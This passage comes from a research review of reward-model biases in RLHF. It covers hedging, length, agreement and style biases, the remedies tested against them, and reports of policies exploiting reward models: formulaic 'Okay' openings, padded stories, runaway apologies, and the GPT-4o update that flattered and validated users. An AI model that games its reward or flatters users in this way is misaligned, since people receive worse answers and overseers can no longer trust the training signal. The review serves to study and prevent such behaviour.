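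Fein and colleagues also report a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models, but the evidence is a correlation. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with a panel of nine others, then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and relative probability under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They may favour its style, or good answers may resemble its writing. Rewriting the same content in different models' styles would help separate these explanations.

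### Removing one direction from the score

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the biases without retraining the reward models. Their projection method estimates the direction in the internal state that corresponds to an unwanted property, and removes it before the model computes the score. For hedging, it works as follows:

1. Write each answer in a hedged version and a direct version.
2. Run both through the reward model and save the final internal state at the last token.
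3. Average the hedged states, subtract the average of the direct states, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
4. For a new answer with internal state h, multiply the corresponding entries of p and h and add up the results. This sum, p·h, measures how much of the direction is present.
5. Subtract (p·h)p from h, and pass the remaining state to the original scoring layer.

If the scoring layer has weights w, the new score is

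original score − (p·h)(w·p).

The correction is the amount of the direction in the answer multiplied by the points the scoring layer gives per unit of it. Suppose a hedged answer has h = (2, 1), the hedging direction is p = (0.6, 0.8) and the scoring weights are w = (1, −2). The answer contains 2 units of the direction, and the scoring layer deducts 1 point for each, so removing the direction raises the score from 0 to 2. A direct answer with none of the direction keeps its score.

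The method almost eliminated the hedging penalty, reducing the average loss of accuracy to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the reward model. Length bias also shrank. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, but Skywork-Llama-8B's rose by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Results for option order improved clearly for some models and changed little for others.

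Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Using the length correction to choose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the newer models changed by 0.2 points or less.

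Removing a direction also removes any useful information in it, so the same correction can remove a bias from one reward model and useful information from another. One test added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each direction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation intact.

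### When a bias and a useful signal share a direction

The projection method failed on agreement with the user. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on a set of varied reasoning tasks, the method reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions the reward model would otherwise have got wrong. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with correct suggestions on such questions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

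A single subtraction can't solve this problem. Suppose a user's suggestion adds 2 points to the suggested answer's score. If the correct answer would otherwise score 1 point higher than the wrong one, suggesting the wrong answer makes the wrong answer win by 1. If the correct answer would otherwise score 1 point lower, suggesting the correct answer makes the correct answer win by 1. Subtracting the 2 points would make the correct answer win in the first case but lose in the second.

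Giving a suggestion no weight would also waste information. Suppose there are two possible answers and users suggest the correct one 70% of the time. If differences in score represent log-odds, a suggestion should raise the suggested answer's score relative to the other's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. A weight of 2 would be too high and a weight of 0 too low. Fein and colleagues removed the whole agreement direction. Removing part of it might have worked better, but would still reduce the effect of correct and wrong suggestions by the same proportion.

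A reward model can treat agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes them. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find such a signal and obtained AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The same kind of classifier separated long and short solutions with AUCs between 0.84 and 1.00. The two kinds of agreement therefore appear hard to separate linearly, although a more complex signal could still exist.

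Agreement with the user may thus be easy to detect and measurably affect the score, yet have no single weight that is right in every case. Developers could collect comparisons in which users make false claims, which could help the reward model learn to represent helpful and harmful agreement separately. They could also check users' claims with another tool. Without this extra information, they can only choose how much helpful agreement to give up for a given reduction in harmful agreement.

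A correction can also be misleading when biases are correlated but have distinct directions. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can shift optimisation towards another, as when a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter but overconfident. They prove that no score calculated only on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects it. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes.

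One reason is that a regression weight depends on the data as well as the reward model. Suppose length z contributes 0.5z − 0.25z² to the score, as it did to the true reward in the earlier two-dimension example. On the starting policy's answers, the best straight-line fit gives length a weight of 0.5, so a developer subtracts 0.5z. The corrected score then has no linear relation to length in that data, and the bias appears to be gone. But among answers with a mean length of 3, the correction makes the penalty for length steeper, changing the slope from −1 to −1.5.

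### Shortcuts from the base model and the dataset

A reward model's score may partly depend on the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten leading open reward models using word lists from psychology. Those built on Llama favoured language about agency (qualities such as competence and ambition), while those built on Gemma favoured language about communion (warmth and relationships). The base model also seems to affect deference, since the three Skywork models share a training procedure but agreed with wrong suggestions at rates from 24% to 43%.

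Other shortcuts come from the preference dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. A pair's *counterfactual memorisation* is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the annotator's choice, minus the average for models trained without it. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the counterfactual memorisation is 0.5. A high value means that the models learned the choice from that annotator's data and could not infer it from other people's.

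The researchers then looked for properties that predict memorisation, including who wrote the answers and 84 features of each text. In PRISM, the identity of the language model behind each answer was one of the strongest predictors. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of models that people usually preferred. When a less popular model had won, they often failed on unseen pairs and could get such pairs right only by memorising them. They also did worse when the same language model had written both answers, because its style did not help identify the winner.

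On unseen pairs, the reward models also tended to favour the longer or more complex answer and the one that did what the user asked. They were more likely to have to memorise pairs in which the annotator chose a brief answer or a refusal. In Community Alignment, the reward models did worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or the topics they discussed.

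Verhoeven and colleagues found the most memorisation in pairs on which annotators had a strong preference, although they had expected a good reward model to learn general rules for easy pairs and memorise only the difficult ones. In PRISM, this may be partly because training took the strength of each annotator's preference into account. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the researchers estimated preference strength from other annotators' ratings and did not give it to the reward models.

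These findings are associations, and the estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was absent from only five training runs. The findings are most convincing where controlled tests give the same result. In those tests, older and newer reward models had opposite length biases, so a shortcut learned from PRISM may not appear in a model trained on other data.

Testing on unseen pairs from PRISM can't show whether a reward model relies on the style of particular language models, because the same 21 language models wrote the training and test answers. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend holding out entire language models or groups of users, so that a reward model can't do well just by recognising which language model wrote an answer or which user judged it.

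## What policies exploit when trained on a reward model

Testing a reward model on fixed answers can reveal many of its biases, but not which ones a policy will exaggerate. To look for these exaggerations, Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter language model, on two open-ended tasks and examined its answers throughout training.

### Rising scores, worse answers

In the counselling task, the policy read part of a conversation between a counsellor and a patient and wrote the counsellor's next reply. The model trained on psychologists' judgements provided the reward. In the writing task, the policy wrote short stories, and a model trained on votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write stories from each other's prompts, provided the reward. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) reports that this reward model picked the more popular of two unseen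 stories 78% of the time. Each training run lasted 200 steps, and at each step the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, for a total of about 100,000 answers.

In each task, an outside benchmark stood in for the true reward. The counselling benchmark was *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the policy plays the counsellor, and another language model grades the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five axes. The writing benchmark was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which a language model grades 96 stories on 22 criteria for a total out of 100.

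When the policy trained on the reward model alone, its reward score kept rising in both tasks, but both benchmark scores rose and then fell. The MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last 50 steps. The writing benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the final step. The real declines may be a little smaller, because each peak is the highest of many noisy scores. Baldo and colleagues describe only one such run for each setting, but the same rise and fall appeared in all four settings.

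MindEval is a reasonable but rough measure of counselling quality. Pombal and colleagues asked four psychologists to grade conversations between simulated patients and three language models. When two models had talked to the same patient, the automatic judge's choice of the better one matched individual psychologists' choices 56% to 77% of the time. The psychologists agreed with each other 53% to 76% of the time. The psychologists also found the simulated patients too cooperative, because they shared information quickly and accepted most suggestions.

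Baldo and colleagues used a cheaper judge, GLM 5.2, and had two other language models grade the same conversations. All three judges gave the policy lower scores at the end of training than at its best. The benchmark isn't fully independent, because Sword Health, the company that produced it, employs most of the researchers who ran this experiment.

### Half the decline came from one axis

MindEval's five axes give a partial breakdown of the decline in counselling.

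| Axis | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | −0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | −0.25 |
| AI-specific communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | −0.77 |

The last axis covers problems typical of language models, such as unnatural or wordy replies, repeated phrases and invented facts. It accounts for half of the fall in the overall score. Clinical accuracy fell least, so the psychologists' preferences seem to have protected clinical content better than natural conversation.

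The other four declines are harder to interpret. One judge graded all five axes after reading the same conversation, so a formulaic style could have lowered its grades on the other axes through a halo effect. The first column also shows every axis at the checkpoint with the best *overall* score, so clinical accuracy might have peaked earlier and already been falling by then.

A reward model might miss repetition across conversations because it learns from comparisons between two replies. A psychologist comparing two replies to one patient can't see that the policy opens most of its other conversations in the same way, so the comparison can't measure a preference about that repetition.

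### "Okay" and "galactic"

The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. Baldo and colleagues point out that one such reply is harmless, and that the problem is using the same opening in so many different situations.

A mild preference in the reward model can produce a habit this strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of replies initially begin with "Okay" and that this opening adds 0.5 points to the score, enough to win 62% of otherwise even comparisons. Under the ideal-policy formula with τ = 0.1, the odds of the opening increase by a factor of e^5, or about 148, so the policy then begins 60% of its replies with "Okay".

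The counselling replies also became longer and combined several habits. In one published example, a patient wrote that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone answered with more than 200 words. It began with "Okay", recapped the patient's week, praised what the patient had noticed, and offered a choice of three exercises. A policy also trained with penalties for such habits replied in 32 words and asked what had happened in that moment.

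In the writing task, the policy came to write on one theme regardless of the prompt, and by the end of training almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic". The reward model may reward the word itself, or it may reward grand stakes or science fiction, which tend to bring the word with them. To find out, researchers could replace the word in finished stories and score them again, then do the same with the whole setting.

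Long stories have a more specific explanation, which is that LitBench dropped every story over 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) from its data. LitBench also found that the more popular story was longer in 65% of its pairs, so it removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. But a policy can write past the token limit, where the balanced pairs provide no information about length. During training on this reward model, a language model looking for exploits repeatedly flagged high-scoring stories of more than 2,000 words, padded with extra scenes and epilogues.

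The reward model was also less reliable on text written by language models, even before anyone optimised against it. In *LitBench*, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and people compared the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest. They chose the highest-scoring story only 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%.

Habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer, even though the reward model doesn't score that reasoning. In the writing task, the share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that habits rewarded in answers can carry over to the reasoning because the reasoning influences the answer. Another possibility is that mentioning the forum helps the policy write the kind of story its members upvoted.

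### Writing penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, looks for exploits while the policy is training and subtracts points for them. It works as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores. It also sees which answers scored above the average for their prompt.
2. The proposer looks for flaws in the high-scoring answers and describes each as a penalty that a judge could check on a single answer. It must find the flaw in answers to at least two prompts.
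3. A second check discards any penalty that overlaps with an existing one. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller language model checks every training answer against the current list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers in a step trigger it.

The policy then trains on

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

In the hypothetical "Okay" example, one penalty would exactly cancel the 0.5-point bonus. A habit worth a full point would still raise the reward, but only by 0.5 points.

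The proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for writing. The most common counselling habits were telling patients what they had realised, asking several questions at once and opening with filler. These became rarer after the penalties were added but persisted until the end of training. "Okay" spread under Dynalize too, until a penalty covered it explicitly. Less common habits, such as putting dashes between nearly every clause, disappeared within a few steps.

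| Task and training | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Average reward score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Policies trained with Dynalize ended with lower reward scores but better benchmark results than policies trained on the reward model alone. Their average benchmark scores late in training were higher than those of the best checkpoints from training on the reward model alone, so stopping that training early would not have done as well. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. Benchmark scores with Dynalize still fell after their peak, but by less than half as much as with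 the reward model alone.

The improvement was uneven across dimensions. Compared with the best checkpoint from reward-model-only training, the late Dynalize policy scored 0.37 higher on AI-specific communication but only 0.07 higher on clinical accuracy. This is unsurprising because many of the penalties target the same wordy, formulaic habits that the communication axis measures.

GLM 5.2 was both the proposer and the main judge, which could have favoured Dynalize. The other two judges also put Dynalize ahead at the end, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect one model's bias, although language models may share a bias against certain habits. Psychologists did not grade the trained policies. The experiments also don't compare Dynalize with a fixed list of the same penalties used from the start, so it is unclear how much of the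 gain comes from updating the list.

On new conversations, over 90% of replies from the policy trained only on the reward model triggered at least one of the 20 counselling penalties, with an average of more than four per reply. The Dynalize policy averaged fewer than two. This difference is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the Dynalize policy was trained against the same list of penalties, and any new habits missing from the list would not be counted.

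The penalties can also be wrong. One applies to hedged observations, such as offering a guess and asking the patient to say if it is wrong, which a counsellor might do out of respect. Four of the 20 penalise explaining how or why a technique works, even though the penalties were checked for overlap, so a single explanation could lose half a point several times. If some patients find such explanations useful, the method could replace one wrong weight with another.

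Baldo and colleagues also trained on longer exchanges, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier conversation as context, so it could detect repetition within a conversation, but still not across conversations. MindEval scores again rose and then fell when the policy trained on the reward model alone, and some of the same habits appeared, including stacked questions and menus of options.

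### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

If developers know which habits a policy exploited, they could train the reward model to score those habits lower and start again. Baldo and colleagues tested this on the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so and training a new reward model. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model, while the rejected reply to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty.

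The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. A policy trained on it still over-optimised, with its MindEval score rising and then falling as the reward score climbed. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new reward model, the proposer wrote 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set.

Some of these exploits were clearly new, including extremely short replies, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." Many of the original penalties were for habits that add words, so the preferred replies in the new pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones, and the new reward model may have learned to reward brevity in general. This resembles the newer reward models that gave lower scores to longer correct solutions after their developers had tried to remove a bias towards length.

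Other exploits, however, resemble earlier ones. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears under the same name in both lists, and roughly half of the new penalties have a close counterpart in the old list, including restating the patient's words and offering a menu of answers. The retraining therefore seems to have left some known exploits in place and failed to prevent new ones.

Test-set accuracy can't explain why. Most test pairs probably contain few of the exaggerated habits, so a reward model could learn to score them lower without becoming more accurate on the test set. Accuracy on held-out pairs that target each exploit would be a better check. If the new reward model still scored stacked questions higher in those pairs, the extra data had not corrected the score. If it scored them lower but the policy still produced them, the correction had not carried over to the policy's new answers.

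How the researchers chose the new pairs may also have limited the correction. Every preferred reply had to score well under the old reward model, so the pairs could pass on any of its biases that the penalties didn't cover. A language model also assigned the labels, without new judgements from psychologists.

This is one round of retraining on one task, so it doesn't prove that several rounds would fail. But it shows a weakness of listing bad dimensions in advance. The list was based on what one policy did under one reward model, and changing the reward model changed which behaviours earned high reward. Developers who rely on such a list still need to check the next policy for behaviours that aren't on it.

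Dynalize is similarly limited because it can penalise a habit only after the habit has appeared in several answers. Each penalty must also apply to a single answer, so to discourage repetition across thousands of replies, the proposer has to ban a particular phrase or structure, even in replies where it would be fine.

### Apologies and longer answers

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a more extreme exploit, in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Apologising raised the policy's score, so it apologised more and more until training collapsed. They present this as a single case and don't report how often the policy apologised or how the reward model acquired the bias. One possible source is training pairs in which a polite refusal beat a harmful answer. An apology would predict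 the annotators' choice in those pairs, but it wouldn't be a reason to prefer other answers.

They also sorted answers by hand into those that exploited the reward model and normal ones, then compared the policy's internal states. The average cosine similarity between states was 0.67 within the exploitative group, 0.75 within the normal group, and 0.45 across the two groups. The internal states therefore contain signs of exploitation, but these may just be shared surface features, such as the apologies.

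The same work shows that a policy can exaggerate one dimension, in this case length, while still improving. Huang and colleagues trained two small chat models with ordinary GRPO and tested them on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. Answers grew 36% longer on average for one model and 17% for the other. Both models' win rates rose by about 10 percentage points, but by only about 7 after correcting for length. Roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent gain therefore depended on longer answers.

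The reward model came from the Skywork V2 family, whose models had given lower scores to longer correct solutions in mathematics. Training a policy on it still made answers to general requests longer. A bias found in a controlled test on one kind of task may therefore not predict the direction in which a policy's behaviour will change on another.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside a laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, which exaggerated agreement with the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

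According to OpenAI's records, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. The usual offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to launch based on the users' response. It changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the sycophancy and began withdrawing the update the next day.

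OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs reward, which would have tested the explanation.

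The proposed mechanism is plausible, because a small change in the weights of two rewards can turn a net penalty for a behaviour into a net reward, even if neither reward model changes. In an invented example, the main reward deducts 0.3 points for needless agreement and the thumbs reward adds 1 point. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, needless agreement lowers the combined reward by 0.17 points. At 30%, it raises the combined reward by 0.09 points, and training starts to increase needless agreement.

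The GPT-4o failure also had a different cause from the counselling one. Even a reward model that predicted users' clicks perfectly might have rewarded sycophancy, because many people like an agreeable answer when they read it. The trial before release also relied on users' immediate reactions, so it had the same weakness.

### Tracing goblins to a reward

A year later, OpenAI traced a less harmful habit to its source with better evidence. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

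OpenAI compared answers to the same training problem with and without words for creatures such as goblins. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This evidence is more direct than the evidence about GPT-4o because it links a particular habit to a particular reward, though the answers could still have differed in other ways, such as being more playful overall. The case shows how a reward can affect a policy, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward came from human preferences, so we can't conclude that annotators preferred answers with creatures.

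The reward applied only when the policy had instructions to be nerdy, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own answers reinforced the habit. It retired the nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. Correcting a reward therefore may not remove a habit that is already in the next model's training data.

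## Using per-dimension information to limit over-optimisation

Relabelling pairs, removing a direction from the score and adding penalties during training all correct a bias that someone has already noticed. Other remedies need different information, and some need no information about preference dimensions.

| Remedy | What developers have to supply |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several reward models |
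| Joint training | Answers scored on named attributes |
| Learned dimensions | The number or size of the parts, but not their meaning |
| Diagnosis after training | Examples of answers that exploit the reward |

With any of these remedies, the policy may exaggerate a dimension that the remedy doesn't cover, and the remedy may remove a useful signal along with a spurious one.

### Ensembles of reward models

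If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will probably get a lower score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this with five reward models trained on the same comparisons and differing only in random seed, which changed the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the data. The policy trained on the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

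In this invented example, the second and third answers are equally bad.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3.3, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

A large error in one model is enough to make the mean score the bad answer higher, but the other two rules still score the good answer higher. When all five models share the error, all three rules score the bad answer higher.

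The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The worst-case and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the worst-case and variance rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the policy's final quality.

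Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

−b × log(average of e^(−score/b)).

A very large b gives the mean, and a b close to zero gives the worst case. Keeping the first two terms of the formula's expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2b. With b = 1, the answer that one model overrates scores 0.6 under the full formula and −0.2 under the variance rule. Both rank it below the good answer, but the variance rule penalises a single large overestimate much more.

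Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Helping or Herding?*, that the five models' errors were less independent than this approach needs. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles with different pretraining runs worked better than those with different fine-tuning seeds.

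Even in the more varied ensembles, members shared errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. The members all learned from the same preference data, so they could all learn the same spurious feature.

A 2026 analysis explains why adding members helps so little. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the variance of the average error of J reward models. If each model's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between errors is ρ, this variance is

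σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60% of a single model's. Adding more models cannot reduce it below 50%, the level reached by averaging two models with independent errors.

Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal the shared part of their error either. Suppose every member adds one point for a compliment. The scores are the same whether compliments are worth a point or every member is wrong by a point. Afrin and Shihab prove that distinguishing these cases requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. If the outside measure is another model, its errors will look like errors that the whole ensemble shares. Using two measures with independent errors, such as an exact check and a separately trained judge, avoids this problem.

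Ensembles can therefore catch an error on a dimension nobody has listed, but only if the members score it differently. They can also discard a useful signal. If four members give an unusually good answer a high score and the fifth doesn't, the worst-case rule uses the fifth member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum was generally worse than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, even after correcting for the arbitrary offset that each reward model can add to its scores for a prompt. Without that correction, a member with a very low offset could supply the minimum for every answer to that prompt, reducing the ensemble to one model.

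Another reason to look for alternatives to ensembles is the compute they need, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls prohibitive for online training. That paper instead has one reward model estimate its own uncertainty, and reduces the influence of answers whose rewards are uncertain. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute, such as several scoring layers on one shared network. But if ensemble members make similar errors because they share pretraining, sharing more of the network is unlikely to make those errors more independent.

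### Joint training on choices and attribute scores

Attribute ratings provide some of the information that choices between answers leave out. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network with two scoring layers. The first learns from ordinary comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The second predicts people's ratings of each answer on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Its loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. Developers can then use the first layer's score alone, the average predicted rating, or the mean of both.

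Each kind of data makes up for a weakness in the other. Choices alone may not distinguish correctness from length, but separate ratings push the shared network to represent the two differently. Ratings are expensive, and a network trained only on a small set of them predicts them poorly, but choices are more plentiful and improve the features that both layers use. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in large samples, joint training gives both layers a lower expected error than separate training, under assumptions that include a positive link between choices and ratings.

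They also prove that an answer's predicted rating, averaged over the named attributes, is at least c times its Bradley-Terry score, minus a constant ε. This bound is useful only if c is positive and ε is small, so that a high score implies a high average rating. Since the theorem assumes that the network's features are bounded, the rating and the score are bounded too, and a large enough ε would satisfy the inequality for any reward model. The bound also covers only the average, so correctness could fall while verbosity rises.

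The out-of-distribution test is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on the Skywork preference dataset, adding attribute ratings only for answers already in that dataset. They then optimised policies on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, using PPO and best-of-n up to n = 405. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback supplied the gold score.

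The jointly trained model's gold score rose steadily under both best-of-n and PPO, even when the policy trained on the Bradley-Terry layer alone. ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality from length, improved modestly with best-of-n but declined under PPO, so controlling length alone was not enough. Averaging two separately trained models, one for choices and one for attributes, worked under PPO but did worse than an ordinary reward model with best-of-n, apparently because the attribute model was weak. With a larger Mistral 7B reward model, the ordinary reward also showed no clear over-optimisation, although joint training still gave better policies.

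Joint training also did better than an ensemble on RewardBench. With 40,000 comparisons, average accuracy was 64.2% for one ordinary reward model, 65.2% for an ensemble of three and 71.0% for the jointly trained model's Bradley-Terry layer. With 400,000 comparisons, the figures were 68.2%, 71.0% and 72.8%. The attribute data in these tests included extra answers, which may explain part of the gain.

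The higher accuracy suggests that adding the ratings didn't displace useful information learned from the comparisons. The method offers less protection against over-optimisation on unlisted dimensions. For example, the Bradley-Terry layer can still reward opening every reply with "Okay", because no attribute rating describes that habit. The steady gold scores show that this didn't cause a visible decline in these runs, at least on dimensions that the gold model measures well.

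### Separating causal from spurious features

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to isolate spurious features without naming them. Their method, CausalRM, works as follows:

1. A language model converts the prompt and answer into an embedding.
2. An encoder turns the embedding into two lists of numbers, a "causal" list of 128 and a "non-causal" list of 512.
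3. The scoring layer reads only the causal list, and learns from annotators' choices.
4. A decoder reconstructs the embedding from both lists, so that information missing from one has to appear in the other.
5. An extra layer tries to predict the choices from the non-causal list. The encoder trains against it, removing whatever makes the prediction succeed.
6. Two further penalties limit how much information each list carries.

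These steps separate information that predicts choices from information that doesn't, but spurious features can also predict choices. In the earlier example where complete answers were never concise, length predicts the choices as well as completeness does, so step 3 favours including length in the causal list and step 5 favours removing it from the non-causal list. Labelling the lists "causal" and "non-causal" doesn't solve the identification problem, so the case for CausalRM depends on its experiments.

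To test robustness to a superficial feature, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. If they added it independently, 64% of pairs had the phrase only in the chosen answer and 4% only in the rejected one, so using it would greatly help a reward model predict the choices. In the test pairs, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers. Accuracy on similar prompts was 11.4 points lower than after training on the original data for a standard reward model, but only 1.7 points lower for CausalRM. This is good evidence that CausalRM is robust to one simple phrase, though its training objective doesn't explain why it ignored the phrase.

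CausalRM also weakened the link between length and reward in mathematics. The researchers grouped correct solutions by length and averaged the reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, against 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for a version of CausalRM with a single list. This is weaker evidence than lengthening the same solution would give, because the longer solutions may belong to different problems.

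In policy training, the results on two sets of mathematics problems were:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model's accuracy on pairs | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| CausalRM's accuracy on pairs | 81.7% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers before PPO | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| Correct answers after PPO, standard reward model | 85.5% | 50.1% |
| Correct answers after PPO, CausalRM | 91.8% | 56.1% |

CausalRM seems to have lost some useful signal on MATH, where it was 1.8 points less accurate than the standard reward model. But the policy trained with CausalRM solved more MATH problems than before training, while the one trained with the standard reward model solved fewer. Very large penalties suppressed the preference signal, so the method still needs some tuning.

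InfoRM, a related method that compresses the embedding into a single list of numbers, failed more severely. The policy trained on it increasingly wrote incomplete solutions without the required final-answer format, and its accuracy on MATH fell to 24.9%. Compressing away information that looked irrelevant did not stop the policy from exploiting a dimension nobody had listed.

### Normalising each dimension and watching for drift

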